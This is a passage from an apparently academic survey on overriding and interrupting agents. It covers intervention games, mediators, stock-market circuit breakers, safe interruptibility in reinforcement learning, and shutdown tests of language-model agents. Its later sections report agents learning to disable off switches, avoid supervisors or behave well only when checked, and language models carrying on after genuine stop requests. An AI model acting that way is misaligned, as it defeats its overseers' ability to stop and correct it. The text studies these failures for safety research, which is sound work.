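Most of the controllers described so far wait for a proposal and then correct it. But an agent that knows how the controller will respond may propose something else in the first place. Game theory predicts what such agents do if they pursue their own interests and know the intervention rule in advance. (Agents that find out about overrides only by trial and error may behave differently.)

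Two users share a wireless network, and each can hold back or overuse it. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B overuses |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A overuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either user could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by overusing. Joint overuse is an equilibrium, because a user who alone held back would drop from 1 to 0. Two self-interested users therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

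Intervention games cover the case where users make their own choices and the controller cannot prevent overuse, but can only ensure that users gain nothing from it.

### Commitment and equilibrium

In Park and van der Schaar's game, the manager announces a rule, the users choose their actions at the same time, and the intervention device then responds to a signal about those actions. What the manager can achieve depends on how accurately the device's signals reflect the users' actions (its monitoring technology) and which actions it can take in response (its intervention capability).

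The threat's effect also depends on whether the manager can commit to carrying it out. Suppose the manager wants the users to earn as much as possible. Once somebody has overused the network, cutting off the service only makes everyone poorer, so a manager who still had a choice would do nothing. Users who expected this would ignore the threat. Park and van der Schaar therefore assume that the manager can commit to the rule, for example by building it into the device as a protocol.

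A rule *sustains* a joint action if that joint action is a Nash equilibrium among users who know the rule. An *intervention equilibrium* is a rule paired with a joint action it sustains, where no other such pair gives the manager a higher payoff. One rule may sustain several joint actions, and Park and van der Schaar assume that the users settle on the one the manager recommends.

An intervention equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of possible actions and signals are finite. Under any fixed rule, the users play an ordinary finite game, which always has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. The proof must also show that the manager has a best rule, rather than an endless series of better and better ones. A rule is a list of probabilities, so any such series contains rules that converge on a limiting rule. If a user could gain by deviating under the limiting rule,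 it could also gain under rules very close to it. The equilibria along the series therefore lead to an equilibrium under the limiting rule, which gives the manager at least the payoff that the series approaches.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the device raises an alarm with probability q if anyone overuses the network and with probability f if nobody does. After an alarm it suspends the service for a while, which costs each user L points. If the other user holds back, holding back pays 3 − fL and overusing pays 5 − qL. Restraint is an equilibrium if 3 − fL ≥ 5 − qL, which means

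L ≥ 2 / (q − f)

With a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the smallest sufficient penalty is 2.5, and each user earns 3 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.75. Nobody overuses the network, so the loss of 0.25 comes entirely from false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.5, the penalty has to be 5, and each user earns only 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. They would be better off without a controller, because they would each earn 1 even if everyone overused the network. A higher false-alarm rate requires a larger penalty and also imposes it more often on users who did nothing wrong. In this game, the controller is worth having only if the detection rate is more than twice the false-alarm rate.

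Because the users share one alarm, joint overuse is also still an equilibrium with a penalty of 2.5. Each user gets 1 − 0.9 × 2.5 = −1.25, but a user who held back alone would get −2.25, because the other user's behaviour would set off the alarm anyway. Each user therefore has to trust the other to follow the recommendation. If the device had a separate, equally accurate alarm for each user and penalised only the user whose alarm went off, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other user did.

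Park and van der Schaar prove that noise keeps the manager from reaching the best possible result in any finite game that meets three conditions: every signal can occur whatever the users do, intervening always lowers the manager's payoff, and the best joint action is not an equilibrium without intervention. To reach that result, the device must never intervene after a signal that can occur. Since every signal can occur, the device would never intervene at all, and at least one user would gain by deviating from the best joint action.

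Small differences in accuracy matter a lot in their gatekeeper example. Each user transmits at level 1 or level 1.19, and the gatekeeper's only signal is service quality, which is either 5 (high) or 1 (low). Quality is low 20 per cent of the time if one user transmits at the higher level and 35 per cent if both do. Their formulas give the following average payoffs per user.

| Low quality when both hold back | No intervention | Best rule | Best result if users simply obeyed |
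|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.60 |
| 6% of the time | 4.28 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| 4% of the time | 4.28 | 4.81 | 4.84 |

At 10 per cent, the manager does best by never intervening. At 4 per cent, the gatekeeper stops the service after about four in five low-quality signals, and both users always hold back.

At 6 per cent, the gatekeeper stops the service after every low-quality signal, yet each user still transmits heavily about 31 per cent of the time. Full restraint would break down here because one user's overuse is slightly harder to detect when the other holds back. Overuse then raises the rate of low-quality signals by 14 percentage points, compared with 15 when the other user is already transmitting heavily. The manager therefore gets a more informative signal by tolerating some overuse.

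### Threats that are never carried out

If the device always detects overuse and never raises a false alarm, a penalty of 2 is enough in the first example, and the users earn the full 3. The device never has to intervene, but both users would behave differently without it, so the number of overrides can be a poor measure of a controller's influence.

Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention*, show that the manager needs to consider only *extreme intervention rules* when monitoring is perfect. Under such a rule, the device does nothing if the users choose the target joint action and takes its harshest action otherwise. If any rule can sustain the target, an extreme intervention rule can. The proof assumes that the same device action is harshest for every user.

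A small threat can be enough to deter overuse. In the earlier network example, a user's payoff is its own usage multiplied by a quality of 12 minus total usage. Without a device, the two users transmit at level 4 and earn 16 each, although they would earn 18 each at level 3. If both are at level 3, one of them can earn 20.25 by moving to 4.5. If a device responded to such a move by transmitting at 0.52, a deviator could earn at most slightly less than 18. Park and van der Schaar show that the necessary level rises with the number of users. By their formula, it is about 2.8 for ten users and always below 6.

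A device that can transmit at level 12 can reduce the quality to zero whatever the users do. It can then sustain any joint action, so a strong threat guarantees that users will obey even a very wasteful recommendation.

Extreme rules also punish mistakes severely. If one user slipped from level 3 to level 4 and the device responded by transmitting at 12, both users would get nothing. Park and van der Schaar therefore propose a gentler rule, under which the device transmits at the amount by which total usage exceeds 6. After the same slip, the device transmits at level 1 and quality drops to 4. The user who slipped earns 16, less than the 18 it would have earned at level 3, so overuse still leaves it worse off. The other user earns 12 despite having done nothing wrong, because the device can't degrade the service for one user alone.

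### When agents meet again

Users who share a network for a long time can also punish one another. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) combines this threat with the threat of an override. How well a future punishment deters users depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number below 1 that gives the value of a point next round compared with a point now. It can also stand for the chance that a user is still in the network next round.

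In the first example, suppose that after any overuse, both users overuse the network forever. A user who breaks the agreement then earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, and restraint holds if δ is at least 0.5. If a gatekeeper instead cuts off the service for good, the user earns 0 in every later round, and restraint holds if δ is at least 0.4. The threat of a cutoff therefore makes cooperation possible among users who are less patient or more likely to leave.

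A central device can also make agents' punishment of a deviator more credible. In one of Xiao and colleagues' models, users send packets through a shared server and punish a deviator by flooding it. This harms the punishers too, so they may be tempted to stop early. If the device adds enough traffic of its own, nobody can gain by stopping. A device that can identify the source of each packet could drop only the deviator's packets, so the other users wouldn't need to punish anyone.

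In simulations, Xiao and colleagues capped the server's capacity at 10 bits per second and guaranteed each user a minimum payoff. Without a device, repeated interaction could no longer deliver that minimum once there were 15 users. In some settings, the device helped very patient users little, and its main benefit was letting less patient users achieve the same result. The analysis assumes that everybody observes every action perfectly, so it leaves out the false alarms that made the threat harmful in the single-round game.

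### Handing over the choice voluntarily

Users cannot escape an intervention device as long as they use the network, but using a *mediator* is optional. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) explain in *Mediators in position auctions* that a mediator follows a plan fixed in advance and acts for players who give it the right to do so, while everyone else remains free to play directly. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators for games in which the players know one another's payoffs.

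Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Applied to the two network users, their mediator holds back for both if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator overuses the network on that user's behalf. A's payoffs are then:

| A's choice | B delegates | B overuses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
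| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Overuse | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if B delegates too. Each user then earns the full 3, compared with 2.75 under the noisy alarm. The mediator doesn't have to detect overuse, because it knows who has delegated and controls their actions.

An agent that delegates proposes no action of its own, so the mediator has nothing to override, unless the agent cannot take back its decision to delegate. Ivanov and colleagues include a *commitment window*, the number of steps for which an agent that delegates must let the mediator act for it. In their experiments, longer windows gave the mediator more power to raise the agents' total reward. A long window is similar to an interruption that the agent agreed to beforehand.

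According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in every symmetric game (one where all players face the same options and payoffs), a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff while making it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. This equilibrium ensures only that no agent gains by leaving alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in the harder requirement that no group of agents gains by leaving together. Ivanov and colleagues left that requirement for later work because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

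Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. When they trained it only to maximise total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate because the mediator's plan did not serve them or because they could exploit those who had delegated. Adding constraints that accounted for the agents' incentives solved this. Unlike a controller with enforcement power, a controller that agents can refuse must therefore make delegating worthwhile for each of them.

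Mediators can also work when agents have private information, but an agent who delegates must then also report some of it. Ashlagi and colleagues studied auctions for advertising positions beside search results, where outside firms often bid on behalf of advertisers. A mediator could bid extremely high for its clients to punish advertisers who bypass it, but the clients might have to pay those bids. Ashlagi and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they required that a client who reports honestly never lose money. They found mediators that meet this requirement for a wide range of auctions, including those in which each winner pays the next-highest bid. They also proved that no such mediator can produce the outcome they wanted in one type of auction where winners pay their own bids.

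The theory usually takes the mediator's plan as given. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, each agent proposes a mediator, and the agents choose among the proposals by approval voting.

### Market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have tried announced overrides on a large scale. A *circuit breaker* stops trading when prices have moved too far, which prevents trades that would otherwise have gone through. The pilot rules described by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set thresholds at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading across the market for 15 minutes if it happens between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m.

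In Park and van der Schaar's game, users choose simultaneously, before the device acts, so none of them can avoid its response. A trader facing a circuit breaker, however, can avoid a halt by selling just before it. The announcement might therefore encourage the selling it was meant to calm.

Suppose a trader wants to sell within the next half-hour. Selling at once costs 1 point because the price is worse, and getting caught by a trading halt would cost 4. If the chance of a halt is 20 per cent, waiting costs 0.8 on average, so the trader waits. But if the other traders all rush to sell, the chance of a halt might rise to 40 per cent. Waiting would then cost 1.6, so this trader would rush too. Both "everyone waits" and "everyone rushes" are Nash equilibria, and the halt rule alone does not determine which one the market reaches.

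Economists call the rush a *magnet effect*, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) attributes it to traders' fear of being unable to sell what they hold. The opposite possibility, that the threshold calms trading, is called the *cooling-off effect*.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect in a mathematical model of a market. As the price approaches the threshold, trading increases and prices swing more widely, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support these predictions. Even with this effect, the circuit breaker in their model can make investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

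China's trading halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 are a prominent case against circuit breakers. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. It is hard to draw a general lesson from two days, especially since nobody can observe how they would have gone without the rule. A market that is already collapsing will show heavy selling just before it reaches the threshold, whether or not traders are rushing to sell before the halt.

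*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies shares that hit their individual price ceilings, the most they may rise in a day, during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of these ceilings became six times as strong when the market index came within 3 per cent of the circuit-breaker threshold. General panic selling would not obviously push shares upwards, so this effect is harder to dismiss as a by-product of the crash. But the study used only a small group of shares.

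The strongest contrary evidence comes from the United States, where circuit breakers halted the whole market four times in March 2020. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) analysed detailed records of trades and quotes around these halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt rather than rush to trade. After trading resumed, returns stabilised on average and selling pressure eased. The WFE represents the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result, but its researchers measured traders' behaviour directly instead of inferring a rush from falling prices.

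Evidence from Tehran does not fit the explanation that the difference comes from China's many individual investors, who may panic more easily than professionals. According to *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), a study of the Tehran exchange found that institutional investors played a larger part in the magnet effect than other investors did. That study concerned limits on price movements, which may affect traders differently from a complete halt. Research on such limits is also divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* cites a magnet effect in Korean shares but a reversal, with prices moving away from the limit, in US Treasury bond futures.

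The effect of a trading halt may also depend on why prices are falling. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which erroneous orders pushed the price down. Price limits and circuit breakers prevented the fall about equally well when they had the same price range and time settings. A halt gives traders time to recognise an error, but it cannot remove a sound reason to sell. According to the paper, real prices often fall for reasons other than erroneous orders, and traders may hurry to sell when a halt depends on a whole index.

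Changing what triggers a trading halt can also reduce the rush. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a price threshold draws the price towards it because investors anticipate the halt. Basing the halt on volatility instead of a particular price level lessens this effect.

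## What do learning agents learn from being overridden?

A learning agent may have to find out about overrides from their effect on its rewards, and it can draw the wrong lesson. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot whose more important job is to go outside for boxes. A person shuts it down outside whenever it rains, so going out earns it only 0.5 on average, while sorting boxes indoors earns 0.6. A robot that learns from these rewards will come to stay in, even though the designers chose the right rewards and the person had a good reason to step in.

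This robot avoids the person only by staying where nobody stops it. Orseau and Armstrong's larger worry is that an agent with more options might learn to disable the stop button.

### When avoiding overrides pays

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the problem can persist however long the agent learns, using an example with two states and two actions, a and b. In state 1, b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

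- If the agent always chooses a and nobody interrupts it, it earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- If the agent always chooses a and interruptions occur in state 2 at least half the time, it earns less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.75. This figure is generous, because it deducts only for the first possible interruption.
- If the agent always chooses b in state 1, it earns 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8.

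The policy that yields the most reward under interruption is therefore to stay in state 1. An agent that follows it is never interrupted again, so nothing it experiences would lead it to change its policy if the interruptions stopped.

Safe interruptibility rules this out. Take an agent that someone has been interrupting, and let h be its history up to time t. Suppose that the interruptions now end for good. Let V^π(h) be the discounted reward that the agent's own policy π would earn from then on, and let V*(h) be the most that any policy could earn. The agent is *safely interruptible* if

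V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t → ∞

This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agent has to do during them, for some schedule on which θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average difference shrink to zero. For the agent that stays in state 1, the difference remains 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 forever.

The definition doesn't require the agent to do well while the interruptions continue. A safely interruptible agent in this example keeps entering state 2 and earns less than the agent that avoids it.

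If learning ends before anyone needs to interrupt the agent, the designer can simply train it without interruptions and add the stop mechanism afterwards. The hard case is an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard algorithms respond differently in that case. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward r just received plus γ times the value of the next state s′, where γ is the discount factor. The *learning rate* α sets how far the entry moves.

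Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Q-learning, the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. In Sarsa, a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose an agent in the two-state example has already learned the correct values for the task without interruptions. In state 1, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1.9. In state 2, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. The agent takes a in state 1, arrives in state 2, and is interrupted and made to take b. Q-learning's new estimate for a in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as before, because a is still the best action in state 2. Sarsa's new estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the agent is interrupted on half of its visits to state 2, Sarsa's estimates for a in state 1 average 1.75. This is less than the 1.9 for b in state 1, so the Sarsa agent will start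 to avoid state 2.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption imposed. In the example, a′ would nearly always be a, and the estimate would stay close to 2.

*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) relates the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to a textbook example in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and sometimes moves at random. Q-learning leads the agent along the edge, where it falls more often during training, while Sarsa keeps it further away. If the cliff were a zone where someone interrupts the agent, Sarsa would steer around it and Q-learning would not.

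The proof for Q-learning requires θ to rise slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets θ to 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, so the agent would still disregard one interruption in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. That would be dangerous if the interruptions were meant to keep a robot from driving off a real cliff. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

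Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but the proof counters the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped because stopping reduces its reward. Whether it resists depends on how it learns. The proof does not guarantee that existing systems are safe to interrupt, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible, especially those that adjust a policy directly.

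Orseau and Armstrong's definition also doesn't suit scheduled interruptions. A robot that stops every night at two o'clock should put down its load beforehand, so it has to take the interruption into account. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

### What the algorithm is trying to satisfy

Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for safety problems. In its experiments, Sarsa adapted to changes in the agent's actions, while Q-learning ignored them. According to Langlois and Everitt, Leike and colleagues suspected that this was because Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy.

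Langlois and Everitt showed that whether a learning algorithm is on-policy doesn't determine how it responds to being overridden. Their Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but learns the same policy as Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, are also on-policy but behave like neither.

An agent's response to overrides depends on its learning objective, the condition that the algorithm's final policy has to satisfy. Langlois and Everitt worked this out for their modified-action model, in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. The objectives of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa refer only to actions the agent itself would choose, so their solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, whatever the overrides are. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's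 result for Q-learning from interruptions to every override the model can describe.

Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, uses the next action actually executed. It therefore accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores the possibility that the controller will override the current action. An agent trained this way may go out of its way to reach a state with fewer overrides, but it has no incentive to disguise its current choice. For some patterns of override, no policy satisfies its objective.

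Evolution strategies maximise the reward the agent actually receives, so when an override would reduce that reward, they can favour any behaviour that avoids it. The agent may move to where the controller can't intervene, or its policy may change in ways that keep the controller from overriding it. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, direct reward maximisation produced an agent that behaved well only where its supervisor was checking.

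### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on versions of the off-switch and whisky worlds described earlier, which Leike and colleagues had designed. In the off-switch world, the agent's shortest route to a goal crosses a square where a supervisor permanently stops it in half of the runs. A detour crosses a button that disables the off switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) lists scores for this environment of 42 for the direct route when nothing stops the agent and 38 for the detour. If a stopped run scored zero, the direct route would average 21, so an agent that counts the interruptions as part of the task has good reason to press the button.

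In the whisky world, drinking earns 5 points, but in the original version 90 per cent of the agent's later moves are then random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and made the drunken moves lead away from the goal, so that drunkenness would still be costly. These were the policies after 100 million training steps:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
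| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm got "no" in both columns, which is the result a designer would want. In both worlds, something outside the policy changes the agent's actions, and an algorithm either accounts for such changes or ignores them. It should ignore them in the off-switch world, because the supervisor's decision to stop the agent should not affect how the agent does its job, but it should account for them in the whisky world, because there the agent causes the damage itself and could have avoided it.

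The designer can get both right by modelling the whisky, but not the supervisor, as part of the environment. In Q-learning, this means recording the action actually carried out when the supervisor intervenes, but the action the agent proposed when the whisky interferes. Someone must therefore decide in advance which disturbances are legitimate overrides.

### Two cars on a narrow road

Overriding one agent can change what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars, one behind the other, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for speed and loses a little for following too closely. Without interruptions, both cars learn to drive fast and keep a large gap.

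Adam often takes control of his car and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns to close the gap, since the penalty for doing so is smaller than what it loses when Adam brakes. When it later snows, Adam wants to slow down but can't do so safely. His car still obeys every command, but the override has become useless because Bob's car has learned to stay close behind.

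Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not be enough, because Adam's braking is part of the environment that Bob's car learns from. A malicious passenger could exploit this by interrupting one car to teach another to drive dangerously.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition is also hard to apply to a group. It compares the agent with the best policy, but which policy is best for Bob's car depends on how Adam's car drives, and both are still learning. Many learning algorithms have no guarantee of settling on a good outcome even without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn at each step. It has two conditions:

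1. Even as θ rises to 1, the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update to a table does not depend on θ.

The second condition means that an agent learns the same thing from a given experience whether or not interruptions are common, but it doesn't ensure that what the agent learns is useful. Interruptions can still influence the outcome because they put the group in some situations more often than others. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may affect which one they reach.

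### Who learned about whose action?

*Joint-action learners* keep a separate table entry for every joint action. In Bob's car, such an agent would record separate values for "Adam's car brakes, mine holds its speed" and "both hold their speed". An interruption changes how often each joint action occurs, but the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the joint action. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these agents have dynamic safe interruptibility if they explore enough and use an update, such as Q-learning's, that does not refer to the interruptions.

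This covers what the agents record but not how they use it. If Bob's car chose its speed by predicting what Adam's car would do next, the prediction would reflect the habit Adam's car has of braking, and the bias could return. Joint-action learners also need to observe every agent's actions, and their tables grow in proportion to the number of joint actions.

*Independent learners* record only their own actions, which needs much less memory but makes them vulnerable. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with two agents, a and b, that each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

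| | b chooses 0 | b chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a chooses 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| a chooses 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose b currently favours 1 but picks at random with probability ε, and that interruptions force a to choose 0 and b to choose 1. When a chooses 0, it earns a point only if b also chooses 0. For this to happen, b must escape interruption, explore, and then happen to pick 0, which has probability

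(1 − θ) × ε / 2

Overriding one agent can change what another learns. Suppose two Q-learning agents, a and b, are rewarded only when both choose 0 or both choose 1. Agent b prefers 1 but explores by picking at random 20 per cent of the time. If nobody interrupts b, a is rewarded for 10 per cent of its choices of 0. If a controller forces b to choose 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, that falls to 1 per cent. Agent a can't observe the interruptions, so its estimate of the value of choosing 0 depends on how often b is interrupted. This happens even though Q-learning is safely interruptible for an agent on its own.

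### Discarding interrupted steps

One fix is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, all the agents leave that step out of their learning. In the game, this leaves only the steps in which b chose freely, and choosing 0 is rewarded in 10 per cent of those whatever θ is. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners have dynamic safe interruptibility under this rule.

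Discarding data can itself mislead an agent, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned. If engineers delete every step that ends with the warehouse robot in the rain, going outside always leads to dry weather in the remaining data, so the robot will overestimate how often it can work there. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because, in their model, the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome of the step. For a given state and joint action, each outcome is therefore as likely in the steps they discard as in those they keep. The proof would not hold if the controller marked a step as interrupted only after seeing its outcome.

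The repair also wastes more data in large groups, because interrupting any one agent removes that step from every agent's data. If a controller interrupts each agent independently in 5 per cent of steps, ten agents keep about 60 per cent of their data and a hundred agents keep about 0.6 per cent.

### What the theorems assume

All of these results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite lookup table. When the agent visits a state, the algorithm changes only that state's entry. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so training on one state can change the agent's behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest training more often on experiences from long after the last interruption, but did not test this.

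The theorems also require full exploration, which takes a very long time. On one of El Mhamdi and colleagues' schedules, θ is 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so it reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps and 0.95 after about 485 million. They designed this schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to be enough in practice. Full exploration also assumes that no mistake is permanent, which is false for a delivery robot that falls down the stairs and can't go back to try another action.

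Independent learners also need a reliable interruption signal. If Bob's car doesn't receive the signal when Adam's car brakes, it keeps that step in its data and the bias returns.

Åslund and colleagues question two further assumptions, that the agent perceives its situation correctly and that the operator can interrupt it anywhere. They describe an agent that the operator can stop in one state but not in another. An attacker or a faulty sensor makes the second state look like the first, so the agent repeats the action that was best in the first. This traps it in the second state, where it incurs a heavy penalty and nobody can stop it. They recommend that agents always keep a small amount of randomness in their choices, so that they have a chance of escaping. This conflicts with the usual aim of strictly following the best policy after learning is complete.

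### Neural networks with memory

Conrad and colleagues trained their drones' neural-network policies with a method similar to discarding interrupted steps. When a supervisor took over, the algorithm did not use that step to make the policy's own proposal more or less likely, because the drone had not carried out that proposal. Unlike El Mhamdi and colleagues, they still used the step to train a second network, which predicts future reward, and they kept the policy's memory running.

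This did not make the policies safe once they regained control. The policy must remember aircraft it can no longer detect, and during a takeover its memory fills with the results of manoeuvres it did not choose. Conrad and colleagues flew each simulated mission twice, with and without an interruption. With an ordinary memory, the interrupted drone later collided in 15 per cent of the pairs in which the uninterrupted drone did not. Clearing the memory when the policy regained control made matters worse, because it also erased useful information.

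Longer takeovers did more harm. One 20-step takeover caused 48 per cent of missions that would otherwise have succeeded to fail, compared with about 30 per cent for four five-step takeovers. The best remedy was to give the network information about the override through a separate channel. Three designs that did this reduced later collisions to between 4 and 6 per cent. Safe interruptibility does not cover this problem, because it concerns what an agent eventually learns, and these policies had already finished learning.

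### Language models

The theorems apply even less directly to agents built on language models. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so an interruption changes its later behaviour only if the developer trains the model on a record of it or the agent keeps notes. People also often interrupt such an agent by sending it a message, and the model still chooses how to respond, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's operator imposes another policy on the agent.

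Gallego ran the off-switch and whisky tests on models that revised a set of written instructions for themselves after each round. When the only feedback was reward, one of the two models learned to avoid the whisky but kept pressing the button, as Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. It had also pressed the button without any feedback, so reward failed to correct the habit rather than creating it. When the model also received a bare warning after each dangerous step, it stopped pressing the button within three rounds. The other model's off-switch results were mixed. These were small tests with three random seeds, but they suggest that a model needs a signal separate from reward to learn to accept an override that lowers its reward.

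An agent can also do well on such a test by accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that one model scored very well on a text version of the off-switch environment. The model's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect and walked straight into it. The score alone would not have distinguished this model from an agent that understood the interruption and accepted it.

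When language models receive an explicit request to stop, they usually comply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recorded software work and gave seven models a way to check whether a request came from their operator. Across three collections of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, with large differences between models. Without the check, every model complied less often on at least one of the two collections tested. The models that obeyed genuine requests most readily were also the easiest to stop with a fake one hidden in their data.

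Researchers disagree about whether the remaining failures show resistance or confusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews earlier tests in which some leading models often kept working despite a shutdown that would have cut their task short. The models had been told to finish the task, so their instructions conflicted, and clearer instructions removed most of the problem. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence about whether AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But Biyani and colleagues found that some agents confirmed the request was genuine and then carried on, citing unfinished work, so confusion about who sent the request can't explain every failure. Their test measures responses to single requests, so it can't show whether the models learned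 this behavior from being interrupted.

The word "interruptibility" has also broadened in meaning. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The document advises developers to put these controls outside the agent's reasoning. Controls placed there can stop an agent whatever it has learned, but redirecting it still depends on how well it adapts.

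Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how agents that carry out tasks on websites handle interruptions. Partway through a task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. When the user added a requirement, the best of six models completed about 55 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest about 23 per cent. Most successes came within ten actions of the change. An agent that learned to carry on as if the interruption had never happened would do badly on these tasks, because the interruption contains information it needs to complete them.

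## When do overrides make a group of agents unstable?

An override can disturb a group even if no agent learns from it. Robots in formation react to one another's positions, and heat pumps on the same cable share a limited supply, so overriding some agents affects the rest. A group is *stable* if it returns to its formation, flow or balance after a disturbance. A shield that enforces safety doesn't guarantee stability, since it may leave robots stuck.

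Control theorists put the deviations of all the agents in one list, x, which is zero when everyone is in place. The group is *exponentially stable* if, for some positive constants c and λ, the size of x after a time t is never more than

c e^(−λt)

times its size at the start. The deviation therefore has to die away at a rate of at least λ in the long run, but if c is greater than 1 it may grow for a while first. An override at the wrong moment can turn that temporary growth into permanent growth.

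### Two stable controllers, one unstable group

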